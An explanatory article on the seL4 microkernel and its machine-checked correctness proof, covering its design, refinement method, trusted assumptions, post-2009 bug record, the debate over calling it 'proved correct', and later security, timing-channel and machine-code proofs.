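# Gerwin Klein and the seL4 proof: what was guaranteed and what it assumes

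## The seL4 kernel and the method of proving it correct

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, written mostly in C, which researchers in Sydney designed with the aim of proving it correct. In 2009 they completed a machine-checked proof that the C code behaves only as a formal specification of the kernel allows. Gerwin Klein led the verification at NICTA (National ICT Australia), a research institute with Australian government funding, while the institute's operating-systems group designed the kernel alongside. Thirteen people signed the paper that announced the result, *seL4* by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009). According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Engineering*, a page of the research group at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) that carries on the work, Klein later set up the company Proofcraft with two other former leaders of the verification, June Andronick and Rafal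 Kolanski. He is now its chief scientist. The Association for Computing Machinery has since given the team its Software System Award, as UNSW (2023) announced.

### Kernels, microkernels and capabilities

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. The hardware and the kernel can limit the damage when an ordinary program goes wrong, but nothing confines the kernel, so one mistake in it can corrupt anything else on the machine. *Operating System Verification*, Klein's survey from early 2009, gives the example of a graphics driver on a network server. The server barely needs the driver, but in Linux or Windows the driver runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a fault in it can take over the whole system.

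Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Using the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that such a system contains thousands of bugs, even assuming that code has improved over the last twenty years. One answer is a microkernel, which leaves out whatever can run as an ordinary program, including the file system, the network software and nearly all device drivers. If the graphics driver then fails, it takes down only the programs that depend on it, and an operator can restart it. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly in 2009 and has between 10,000 and 12,000 lines today. It belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, which are known for their speed. Speed matters because programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages through the kernel, and slow messaging was the standard objection to microkernels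 in the 1990s.

seL4 keeps only a short list of objects. Threads execute code, address spaces determine which memory a thread can access, and endpoints let programs exchange messages. Free memory is also an object, called untyped memory, and a program that wants a new thread or endpoint must give the kernel some untyped memory to "retype" into one. To use any object, a program must hold a capability, which is a token that names the object and carries certain rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), a later and fuller account, lists only six system calls. Five of them require a capability, and the sixth just gives up the processor.

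Suppose a thermometer program has to report to a logging program, and a third program, the manager, holds some untyped memory. The manager calls the kernel to retype part of that memory into an endpoint and gets back a capability for the endpoint. From this it derives two more capabilities, and gives the logger the one for receiving and the thermometer the one for sending. The manager can mark the sending capability with a number, called a badge. When the thermometer sends a reading, the kernel delivers the badge with it, so the logger can identify which capability the sender used. The thermometer cannot alter the badge, and it cannot read the logger's memory because it holds no capability for that memory. A program without a capability for the endpoint cannot use the channel. The manager can close the channel by revoking the capabilities it handed out.

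### Earlier attempts

People had been trying to verify kernels since the 1970s. The UCLA Secure Unix project took much the same approach as seL4, and its team finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs in about five person-years. The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), from the same period, had an elaborate 17-layer design but only a few illustrative proofs. KIT, a 1980s kernel of some 300 instructions, had a complete proof. The German project Verisoft, a contemporary of seL4, set out to verify everything from the processor's gates to an email client, but on a processor that hardly anyone used, and Klein and colleagues report that it accepted a kernel a hundred times slower. The UCLA system was also slow, in some cases by a factor of ten. In their 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues attribute this to simplifications made for the proof, whereas Klein's survey reports that the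 UCLA team attributed it to their compiler and the time taken to switch between programs. Nobody had yet verified a kernel that an engineer would choose for its performance. The seL4 team aimed to stay within 10% of L4's speed.

### Machine-checked proof

The team wrote its proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A person states a theorem in formal logic and guides the proof, and the software fills in routine steps and checks that everything follows from the rules of the logic. Machine checking is necessary because proofs about kernels are long, detailed and repetitive, which makes them very hard for people to check reliably.

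Trust in the proof then depends on Isabelle/HOL, which is itself a large program. Only a small core of it can create a theorem, and the functions in that core correspond directly to the axioms and rules of the logic. Everything else, including the automatic search, has to go through the core, so a bug in the search may stop a user from proving something true but cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate program to check. In *seL4*, the 2010 version of the paper for a wider readership, Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate that such a checker would take a few hundred lines. Klein regards the correctness of the proofs as essentially a solved problem and worries more about whether people write down the right formulas. In symbols, "for every x there is a y" and "there is a y for every x" differ only in the order of the quantifiers, which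 an untrained reader can easily miss, and there are many places in a large specification to make this mistake.

The 2010 paper illustrates what proof adds to testing with a fragment of C that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, with x = 4, y = 2 and then x = 8, y = 16, execute every line and every branch, and both pass. The program still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0. Any competent tester would find these two cases, but nobody can be sure of having found every such case in ten thousand lines of kernel code. A proof must show that the divisor in each division is never zero for any input that can reach it, and for this fragment the attempt fails at once.

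Static analysis tools also examine code without running it, and unlike interactive proof they do so automatically. At best, though, they show that certain kinds of defect, such as buffer overruns, are absent. A kernel with none of those defects could still deliver a message to the wrong program. To rule that out, someone has to write down what the kernel should do and compare the code with it, in a logic expressive enough for both. No automatic method of the time could handle that for a whole microkernel.

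### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof compares three layers of description of the same kernel. The top layer is the abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, which describes what every kernel call does but not how. It uses sets, lists and trees where the real kernel has pointers, and where several outcomes would be acceptable, it allows all of them. The executable specification below it is deterministic and much more detailed, at 13,000 lines. For example, the abstract specification records which capability derives from which as a tree, while the executable one uses a doubly linked list with explicit pointer updates. The bottom layer is the C code that the compiler receives, translated into Isabelle/HOL by a tool.

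The kernel's designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language close in notation to Isabelle/HOL, and a translation program turned its 5,700 lines into logic to produce the executable specification. This approach suited both operating-systems developers, who tend to start from the hardware and work up, and verification researchers, who tend to start from a clean model and work down. The designers could connect the prototype to a simulated processor, run real programs on it, and try out a change in days instead of weeks. The verification team got a formal model of each version with little extra work.

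The prototype could not serve as the kernel. A Haskell program needs a runtime system far bigger than seL4, which would also have to be verified, and which pauses now and then to reclaim memory. Such pauses are unacceptable in a system with deadlines. A translator from Haskell to C would have made the proof simpler but removed most chances to tune the code for speed, so programmers rewrote the prototype in C by hand. The proof does not depend on this rewrite being faithful, because it compares the finished C with the executable specification, and a programmer's mistake would make a step of the proof fail. Errors in translating the Haskell into the executable specification are also harmless, since the Haskell is not part of the chain of proof.

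### Refinement and forward simulation

The relation between the layers is refinement. A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows everything the concrete system can do. The concrete system may do less, because it can settle choices that the abstract one leaves open. If someone has proved that whenever condition P holds before an abstract kernel call, condition Q holds after it, refinement implies the same result for the C code without a second proof.

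Checking every possible run of a kernel one by one is hopeless, as there are infinitely many. Forward simulation reduces the task to single steps. Treat each layer as a machine that moves from state to state, and then:

1. Choose a relation R that links an abstract state σ to a concrete state s when both describe the same situation. For anything visible from outside the kernel, R demands that the two be equal.
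2. Show that the two machines start in linked states.
3. Take any linked pair σ and s, and any step the concrete machine can make from s to a new state s′. Show that the abstract machine can make a matching step from σ to some σ′, and that R links σ′ to s′.

In symbols, the third task is to prove

∀ σ, s, s′. R(σ, s) ∧ s → s′ ⟹ ∃ σ′. σ → σ′ ∧ R(σ′, s′)

If this holds for every kind of step, it holds for runs of any length, because each step ends in a linked pair from which the next can begin. Every concrete step must have a matching abstract step, but not every abstract step needs a concrete one, so a lower layer can settle a choice that the layer above leaves open. The model also includes user programs. A user program's step may change the memory accessible to that program in any way, so the proof covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones.

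The team made this argument twice, once between the abstract and executable specifications and once between the executable specification and the C code. Refinement composes, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The upper proof alone came to 100,000 lines, and Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) describe the method that let several people work on it at once, largely independently.

### The scheduler in all three layers

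The kernel's scheduler decides which thread runs next. The abstract specification describes it in four lines. The scheduler collects the set of all runnable threads and switches to any one of them, or else it switches to the idle thread, which does nothing. These lines set no policy for choosing and, taken literally, would even permit a scheduler that always idles, so any guarantee about priorities has to come from the next layer down.

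The executable specification implements this choice as a search. The kernel goes through the queue of threads at each priority, from highest to lowest, removing threads that are not runnable until it finds one that is and switches to it. If no queue contains a runnable thread, it switches to the idle thread. The simulation proof has to show that the abstract scheduler could have done whatever this search does. It could have, because any thread that passes the runnable check is in the abstract set, and idling is always permitted. The team also had to prove that the queues agree with the threads' own states, because the queues duplicate that information only so that the kernel can find a thread quickly.

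In C the queues become an array with one entry per priority, and each entry leads to a linked list of threads. Klein and colleagues print the function that changes a thread's priority. If the thread is in a queue, the function removes it from the queue for its old priority. It then adds the thread to the queue for the new priority if the thread is runnable, and marks it as not queued if it isn't. Last, it records the new priority. The relation R has to connect the array and its pointers with the plain lists of the executable specification. If a programmer typed the new priority where the old one belongs, the code would compile, and it would work whenever the two were equal. But when they differed, the C queues would no longer match the lists in the layer above, no suitable σ′ would exist, and the proof would stop at that line.

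### Designing a kernel for proof

Statements like "the queues agree with the thread states" are invariants, meaning that they hold before and after every kernel call. Around 80% of the properties in the seL4 proof concern keeping invariants true. They take a lot of work to prove because someone must check the functions that handle the queues and also show that no other pointer operation in the kernel damages them. Heiser says that verification effort grows roughly as n², where n is the size of the specification. Splitting a system into k independent modules could in theory reduce this to k(n/k)², or n²/k. A microkernel is hard to split because its designers have already moved out everything separable, and the remaining parts depend heavily on each other. The team therefore had to keep the kernel simple in other ways.

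The verified kernel runs on one processor, so no second processor can change its data halfway through a call. In 2026 the proofs still cover only a single core, though work on a multicore arrangement is under way. Interrupts, which are signals from devices that need a response, raise a similar problem because they could break into a kernel call at any point. seL4 therefore keeps them disabled while the kernel runs. Most calls are short enough for this to do no harm, but deleting an object can take very long, so the kernel checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen places. If it finds one, it records how far the deletion has got, exits the call cleanly, handles the interrupt and restarts the call. The proof therefore never has to consider two kernel activities interleaved. By contrast, the Fiasco kernel, a relative of seL4, allowed interrupts almost everywhere, and an earlier project to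 verify it never completed a substantial part of the code. Fiasco was also written in C++, which is harder to model, so interrupts may be only part of the reason.

Except for a simple timer driver, drivers run as ordinary programs, which keeps the most error-prone code out of both the kernel and the proof. Memory allocation is the least conventional of these choices. User programs decide who gets memory, and the kernel carries out the retyping they request after checking that the new object fits inside the untyped region and overlaps nothing else. The team had to prove only that this mechanism is safe, not that any allocation policy is sensible. Klein and colleagues admit that the policy still matters outside the kernel, since the rest of the system relies on the program that makes those decisions. That program can be verified separately, in a proof that takes the kernel's verified behaviour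 as given.

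## The 2009 proof of the C code and what it took on trust

On 29 July 2009 the team removed the last "sorry" from its proof. In Isabelle/HOL, "sorry" marks a statement assumed but not yet proved. The seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, gives this date in its *seL4 News* and celebrates it every year.

Klein and colleagues proved three theorems about a computer modelled with three different kernels. M_A has the abstract specification as its kernel, M_E has the executable specification, and M_C has the C code. The hardware model and the user programs, including hostile ones, are the same in all three machines. They used one simulation argument to prove that M_E refines M_A and another to prove that M_C refines M_E. They then combined these results to prove that M_C refines M_A.

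The theorems cover roughly 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, on one processor design (ARMv6) and one development board. The team left out about 1,200 lines that run only at start-up. The theorems also did not yet cover the C code for the fastest message route. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message using this code, compared with 206 for a hand-written assembly route in OKL4, another L4 kernel. The 2014 account by Klein and colleagues includes a proof for a fast route of this kind.

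### What follows from the theorems

The simulation condition alone does not rule out a crash or an infinite loop. In either case the C code reaches no new state s′, so the abstract machine has nothing to match and the condition still holds. The team therefore proved a stronger condition, under which the lower layer never fails, and also proved that every kernel call terminates and returns to a user program.

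To show that the C code never fails, the team had to prove that each risky operation was safe. For each read or write through a pointer, the translation into Isabelle/HOL requires a proof that the pointer is not null and that its address is correctly aligned. It requires similar proofs for the other restrictions in the C standard. With all of these complete, the kernel cannot access a null pointer, divide by zero or do anything else whose effect the C language leaves undefined.

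In a buffer overflow, the kernel copies more data into a region than fits there, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. The model treats memory as bytes at addresses, so the overwritten bytes would belong to some other object. No step of the abstract kernel makes such a change, so the relation R would no longer hold and the simulation proof would fail. The abstract specification also defines how programs encode system call arguments in binary and how the kernel reports errors, so the theorems cover the kernel's checks for malformed arguments that an attacker might pass.

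The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* also lists the absence of memory leaks among the proof's consequences. An older text by Trustworthy Systems is more careful and attributes this partly to the kernel's design, in which user programs supply the memory for kernel objects. Those programs may run out of memory, but the kernel never will.

### Why the kernel can safely reuse memory

During the verification, the team proved more than 150 invariants. A type-safe language could enforce some of them, for example that kernel objects do not overlap and that a reference to a thread actually points to one. Others are specific to seL4. The hardest of these concern deletion, because the same address may afterwards hold an object of a different type.

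Suppose the manager from the thermometer example wants to turn the endpoint's memory into a page table, which determines what memory a program can access. If a reference to the old endpoint survived anywhere, the kernel might later follow it and write message data into the page table. Searching the whole system for such references would be slow. Instead, the kernel checks whether the untyped capability for that region has any children in the tree of capability derivations. This takes one simple comparison of pointers, and it is enough because of three invariants, here slightly simplified:

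1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object inside an untyped region is a descendant of the capability for that region.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or through other objects. For instance, a thread waiting at an endpoint and the endpoint itself refer to each other.

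If the untyped capability has no children, the second invariant implies that no capability to any object in the region exists. The first then implies that the objects there contain no references, and the third implies that nothing outside refers to them, because they would have to contain a reference back. The kernel can therefore reuse the memory. The team also had to prove that deletion preserves these three invariants and all the others. It allowed a few references to dangle temporarily, such as some in ARM page tables, when it could prove that the kernel never uses them.

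### The defects that the proof exposed

Before the C verification started in earnest, student projects and the port to x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof then uncovered another 144. These figures are not a fair comparison of proof with testing, because the first 16 were found through ordinary use and porting rather than a systematic search for bugs.

The 144 bugs were mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and places a programmer had forgotten to update when the specification changed. None was a flaw in an algorithm. Even so, many of the simple mistakes the project found could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the kernel mishandled the 0xFF that the ARM interrupt controller returns when no interrupt is active. Most of the kernel checked for 0xFF, but one place checked for NULL, which is zero, and would have treated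 0xFF as a real interrupt.

The earlier proof, between the two specifications, had exposed the design flaws. It led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Typical bugs were a missing check on user input, or a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant. The other changes only made the proof more convenient.

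A failed proof step shows that two descriptions disagree, but people have to decide which to correct. During the C proof, the team made 34 changes to the specifications because the code had limits that users ought to know about, such as the maximum size of an address-space identifier.

### The trusted base, item by item

The theorems apply to a real machine only if the unproved parts work as the model assumes. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions. The main differences from the 2009 list are that it no longer includes the compiler and linker for some configurations, and that it adds entries for devices that write to memory directly and for information channels. The entry on information channels matters only for the later confidentiality proof.

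In 2009 the team trusted the compiler, GCC, and its own model of the C language. If GCC and the model interpreted a line differently, the theorem would not describe the program that actually runs. This could easily happen, because GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and, as Heiser points out, the C standard is ambiguous. For instance, C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the team had to show that the order made no difference in the kernel's code. The team also did not trust GCC to pack several small values into one machine word, so it wrote a tool that generates the C code for this and a proof that the code is correct.

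The team later removed the compiler and linker from the trusted base on some platforms by checking the machine code itself. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists this check for a 32-bit Arm board but not for 64-bit x86, where users still have to trust the compiler. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a recent example of this risk on RISC-V chips, where GCC 14.2 miscompiled seL4_Yield, the call a program uses to give up the processor.

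The proof still assumes that the kernel's hand-written assembly is correct. The kernel has about 340 lines of it on Arm and a similar amount on other processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware. When the kernel switches threads, this code saves one thread's registers and loads the other's, and if it misses a register, one thread can corrupt another's data. The July 2026 release fixed a mistake of this kind on Arm processors running virtual machines, where the kernel failed to switch a register called PAR_EL1 properly. A thread could overwrite another thread's value in that register if the timing was right. The mistake also affected verified configurations.

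The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has to put the kernel's data structures into a consistent initial state. The simulation argument starts from that state, so if the boot code sets it up incorrectly, an invariant may be false before the first system call. The team proved an earlier version of the boot design correct down to the executable specification, but as of 2026 no verified configuration includes start-up.

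The proof also still assumes that the kernel manages caches and address translations correctly. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in caches, and recent address translations in a table called the TLB. When the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program, it must clear the old translation, or the program could keep using the page. The model leaves out both the caches and the TLB, and assumes that the functions managing them work and do not disturb the kernel's memory. In 2009 the team relied on ordinary testing to check this.

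In 2026, a bug turned up in this area that the seL4 Foundation rated critical. On 32-bit Arm, if a program requested cache maintenance for a page that was no longer mapped, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the system crashed. The bug had been present in all previous versions, including verified configurations. To trigger it, a program needed authority to map and unmap page tables, which the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components.

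The team fully verified how the kernel uses address translation to protect programs from each other. But the processor also translates the kernel's own memory accesses, while the C model treats kernel memory as one flat, stable array. To justify that model, the team proved that every address space contains the same fixed mapping of kernel memory, along with other conditions. People drew up the list of conditions by hand, and Isabelle/HOL could not check that it was complete. As of 2026, the seL4 Foundation still asks readers to trust the team on this point.

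The 2009 paper's stated assumptions do not mention direct memory access (DMA), which network cards and disk controllers often use to write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious driver could use it to make its device overwrite the kernel. Current processors often have a unit that restricts which memory a device can access, but none of the verified configurations account for it. The proofs therefore carry over to a system only if it has no devices that use DMA or if someone has verified their drivers. This weakens one advantage of a microkernel, since a network driver that runs as an ordinary program can still break the kernel.

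Finally, the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, whereas the model assumes that a cell changes only when something writes to it. Heiser says that in such cases "all bets are off". The Foundation thinks further proofs could in principle remove the software assumptions, although combining the proofs in one framework is still hard. Some assumption about the physical machine will always remain.

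### The record since 2009

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of use and hundreds of tests for every code change. In the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unproved code in the verified configurations. Unverified configurations, even mature ones such as the multicore version, also had defects.

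The release notes show how serious errors in the unverified code could be. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) reports a null-pointer access that could crash the multicore version on Arm when it ran virtual machines. The proof excludes this kind of error in the verified versions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a crash bug, present since version 4.0.0, in the unverified support for virtual machines on x86. The 2026 release fixed a worse flaw in the same area, which could allow a malicious virtual machine and its monitor program, acting together, to run arbitrary code inside the kernel.

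The claim of zero defects depends partly on which faults are counted. The 2024 release also fixed a fault on some Arm platforms where accesses that bypassed the cache could still read a page's old contents after the kernel had cleared it. The seL4 Foundation acknowledged that this "breaks functional correctness" in one sense, but the fault is not counted because cache handling is one of the proof's assumptions.

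That claim comes from the project itself, though outside reports are consistent with it. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, a company that builds on seL4, reported and fixed the x86 crash of 2025. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported two potential problems in address-translation code, neither of which caused an error. Both organisations have ties to the project, Neutrality as a member of the seL4 Foundation and the Centre as a supporter of seL4 verification. Later in 2026, version 17.0.0 followed an audit of the unproved code. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of issues in that audit, and says these also lay outside the proofs.

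The seL4 Foundation also cites independent evidence from CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reports that about six CPU-years of testing CompCert revealed none of the middle-stage bugs found in every other compiler tested. This supports the general point that a proof of this kind holds up against determined testing, although it is not a test of seL4.

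### The dispute over "proved correct"

A user whose verified kernel crashed because of the cache fault might ask what "verified" meant. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, argue that experts and non-experts understand such words differently. Experts take a security proof to cover attackers with the particular powers that its model gives them, while non-experts tend to assume that it covers every possible attack. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable", "bug free" or "zero bugs". Yet the project's own explanation of why the proofs don't guarantee this was near the top of the results for "seL4 proofs".

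This criticism comes partly from inside the project, since Toby Murray had worked on the seL4 proofs. He and van Oorschot compare the list of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which most readers never check and most could not judge if they did. Even experts find it hard. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach two lectures on it. It is also hard to tell how much of the guarantee is left when one assumption fails. Murray and van Oorschot add that civil engineers use mathematics all the time, yet nobody describes a bridge as "proved" safe.

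Klein had already answered this in 2009. In an explanation for a general audience, which Murray and van Oorschot quote, he said that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that anyone attacking or defending the kernel can concentrate on what remains. He called it "not an absolute guarantee or a silver bullet". The seL4 Foundation also says that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because checking a short, explicit list takes far less work than checking thousands of lines of code. Members of the team have also warned against overselling the proof. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick rejects the inference from "verified" to "0 bugs" and cautions that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems.

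Still, the team has sometimes worded its claims in ways that encourage the stronger reading. The abstract of the 2009 paper opens by calling complete formal verification the only known way to guarantee that a system has no programming errors. The assumptions come two sentences later, and a reader could easily remember only the opening claim.

The cache fault of 2026 gives some support to both sides. The published assumptions had included cache management since 2009, so anyone who followed Klein's advice would have been looking in the right area. But the fault had been in every version until then. A short list of assumptions makes an audit much easier, but someone still has to do it, and a customer who takes "proved correct" at face value may not see the need.

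## Security and machine-code proofs, from 2011

The 2009 theorems relate the kernel's code to its specification, so they do not rule out mistakes in the specification. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has no more bugs than the specification, and they accepted that this is partly true. Their remedy was to prove that the specification has properties users want, in particular security properties. Heiser points out that such work can never be complete, because people's expectations of a kernel are informal and nobody can prove that a formal specification meets all of them. Still, a customer can judge a theorem like "this program cannot change that program's memory" much more easily than the whole specification.

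Heiser (2022) dates the proof of integrity to August 2011 and the proof of confidentiality to May 2013. A check of the compiled machine code followed in June 2013.

### Access policies and integrity

Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority to do so. This is awkward to state in terms of the kernel's records, which are too detailed. Most authority lies in capabilities, but some is implicit. When the thermometer program from the earlier example sends a reading to a waiting logger, the kernel switches the logger's thread from blocked to running, although the thermometer program holds no capability to that thread. So it would be wrong to require that programs change only the objects they hold capabilities for.

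Instead, the team described authority with a directed graph, the access policy. The system's designer gives every thread and object a label, and a single label can cover thousands of objects. Arrows between labels show kinds of authority, such as Read, Write, Receive, Grant (passing on capabilities) and Control (determining completely how an object behaves). For the two programs, the graph is:

Thermometer —Send→ Channel ←Receive— Logger

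The Thermometer label covers the thermometer program's thread, memory pages and stored capabilities, and the Logger label covers the same things for the logger. A kernel state s conforms to a policy p if no program has more authority in s than p gives it.

Authority can change while programs run, so the team proved a theorem called authority confinement, which states that if s conforms to p and a kernel call leads from s to s′, then s′ also conforms to p. This cannot hold for every graph, since a program with a Grant arrow to another could increase the other's authority. The theorem therefore requires that no Grant arrow connects different labels, that the calling program has no Control over another label, and that each label has full authority over itself. Because the condition on Control applies only to the calling program, a system may include a trusted program like the manager, which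 controls the memory behind the channel, but someone must verify separately that the manager does not misuse that control.

The integrity theorem limits what one kernel call can change. If s conforms to p, then every difference between s and s′ is one that p authorises for the calling program. Suppose the logger is waiting at the endpoint and keeps its log in private memory. When the thermometer sends a reading, the kernel may deliver it and wake the logger, because the Send and Receive arrows authorise this. It may also change anything under the Thermometer label, but not the log. This holds even if an attacker has taken over the thermometer and tries every possible call, because the theorem assumes nothing about the program's code. Authority confinement ensures that p still fits the new state, so the same argument applies to every later call. If the specification had mistakenly let a sender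 overwrite the receiver's log, the 2009 proof could still have succeeded, but the integrity proof would have failed.

The two proofs took four months, 7.4 person-months of work and 10,500 lines of Isabelle. The effort was small because the team worked on the abstract specification, and refinement then carried both results over to the C code. The team could also reuse the invariants from the earlier proof.

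### Confidentiality and the comparison of two runs

Confidentiality is harder to state, because comparing the kernel's state before and after a call shows what a program changed but not what it learned. The team therefore compared two runs. Suppose a third program, a key store, holds a secret key, and the policy gives it no route to the logger. If two copies of the machine start out differing only in the key, and everything the logger can observe is the same in both runs, the logger has learned nothing about the key. This property is called noninterference.

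The team divided the system into partitions for the proof, one for each program's label and one for the scheduler. Information may flow from partition Q to partition P, written Q ⇝ P, if the access policy lets Q affect something that P can observe. The thermometer's endpoint therefore carries information both ways, because a sender must wait until the receiver is ready, which reveals something about the receiver. The scheduler may send information to every partition, since each can observe when it is running. No other partition may send information to the scheduler, because secrets could then spread through it to the whole system.

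Let Q be the partition that is running, and write s ≈ₚ t if states s and t look the same to P. Leaving out the details of scheduling, the condition for a single step is

s ≈ₚ t ∧ (Q ⇝ P ⟹ s ≈_Q t) ∧ s → s′ ∧ t → t′ ⟹ s′ ≈ₚ t′

P's view after the step can depend only on its own view before the step and, if the policy allows, on Q's view. The policy may also require information flowing from a secret partition to a public one to pass through a trusted program, which could check or encrypt it.

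The original abstract specification was unsuitable for this proof because it left choices open. Suppose a specification sets a variable v1 to either 0 or 1, and another partition holds a secret v2. A programmer could then write:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

This code correctly refines the specification, which allows both results, but anyone who reads v1 also learns whether v2 is zero. A confidentiality proof for the looser specification would therefore not guarantee confidentiality in the C code. So the team wrote a second version of the abstract specification with no open choices that a partition could observe. They kept the original because it simplifies other proofs and leaves room for different schedulers later.

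The kernel's scheduler also had to change because it picked threads by priority across the whole system, so whether the key store had work to do could affect when the logger ran. The new scheduler gives each partition, now called a domain, a fixed time slice in a fixed rotation, and uses priorities only within a domain. The confidentiality project took 40.7 person-months over 21 months, including 18.5 person-months to remove the open choices and repair the earlier proofs, and 20.4 for confidentiality itself. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof on the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

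The theorem comes with conditions that a system designer has to meet:

- All interrupts except the timer's must be off, and no program may have the authority to turn them on. seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.
- No partition may have the authority to destroy something it shares with another, because the other could notice.
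- The system must start in a state that conforms to the policy.

The theorem also treats the schedule as public, so every partition can work out how much time has passed. Klein and colleagues consider such restrictions normal for high-security systems. But the confidentiality theorem does not cover an ordinary system whose network driver relies on interrupts, even if the integrity theorem still does.

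The original proof was for 32-bit Arm. The seL4 Foundation later announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V in *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*. Proofcraft completed the proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026, according to the Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the 64-bit Arm proofs were the first to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where data may remain after the kernel switches to another thread, so the team needed new proof techniques.

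### Timing channels and time protection

Klein and colleagues say the confidentiality theorem is not "an iron-clad statement of security". The formal models leave out time and most of the processor's internal state, including its caches. If the kernel read any of this hidden state and exposed its value to a partition, the value would appear in the proof as an open choice that the team would have had to deal with. But the proof does not cover hidden state that the kernel never reads.

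Two programs can use a cache to communicate in secret. Suppose the key store contains malicious code and a spy program runs in another domain. The spy first fills part of the cache with its own data. To send a 1, the key store reads enough of its own memory to push the spy's data out of the cache, and to send a 0 it leaves the cache alone. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads, and slow reads mean 1. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so this does not contradict any of the theorems.

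In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued that operating systems should prevent such leaks just as they protect memory, and they built an experimental version of seL4 to do it. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the larger caches. It cannot divide the small caches and prediction tables inside a processor core, so it resets them to fixed contents whenever it switches domains. It then waits until a set time before starting the next domain, so that the duration of the switch reveals nothing.

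This only works if the hardware supports it. Sison (2026) recalls in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors in Ge's tests had no instruction for flushing many of these tables, so the kernel could not close some of the channels. The UNSW group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an open-source RISC-V design with an instruction that flushes all such state in the core and waits until a set time.

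*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof is feasible on hardware with the right support. Klein also co-authored *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the domain scheduler and the existing confidentiality proofs. The original plan was to have the abstract specification record every address the kernel touches, and to prove that these addresses always belong to the current domain. But many existing proofs broke because they relied on certain operations changing nothing, and those operations now changed the record. Sison (2026) counts more than 685 breakages, on top of those the team had already fixed, in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

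The team now uses an invariant instead, that references in kernel objects never point outside a set of addresses fixed in advance. In June 2026 the team was still proving this invariant for the abstract specification and planned to extend the proof to the C code next. These proofs cover only domains that are completely isolated from each other. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) also sets out plans for one-way communication between domains that leaks no timing information backwards, which the team has not yet verified. seL4's confidentiality theorem therefore does not yet exclude timing channels on any processor.

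### Checking the machine code

The security theorems hold for the C code, but a processor runs the compiler's output. Translation validation does not try to prove the compiler correct. A tool compares one particular compiled kernel with its C source, function by function:

1. On the machine side, it starts from a formal model of the ARM instructions, built at Cambridge in the proof assistant HOL4. A decompiler turns the bytes of each compiled function into a logical description of their effect.
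2. On the C side, it starts from the Isabelle/HOL model of the code that the 2009 proof used. It moves the global variables into ordinary addressable memory, to bring the model closer to the machine code.
3. It converts both descriptions into a common graph form that shows the operations and the order in which they run.
4. Automatic solvers then try to show that the machine-code graph does only what the C graph allows, whatever the input. The tool tries the solver Z3 first, with a short time limit, because Z3 is fast. SONOLAR is slower but better at reasoning about memory and machine words.

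Loops make the comparison harder. The compiler may unroll a loop for speed, so that one pass in the machine code does the work of several passes in C. The tool searches for points where the two executions correspond and proves by induction that they agree every time they reach them.

The tool can also use the invariants from the earlier proof, which supply facts about memory that the C standard alone does not guarantee. Kernel developers deliberately depart from the standard in places, and Klein and colleagues say that validation methods that assume the standard typically fail on such code.

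In 2014 the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except the machine-interface functions, when GCC 4.5.1 compiled the kernel at optimisation level O1. The machine-interface functions use instructions that the ARM model lacked, and the 2009 proof had already assumed those functions were correct. The check also failed on the newer fast route for messages, which contains some of the same instructions.

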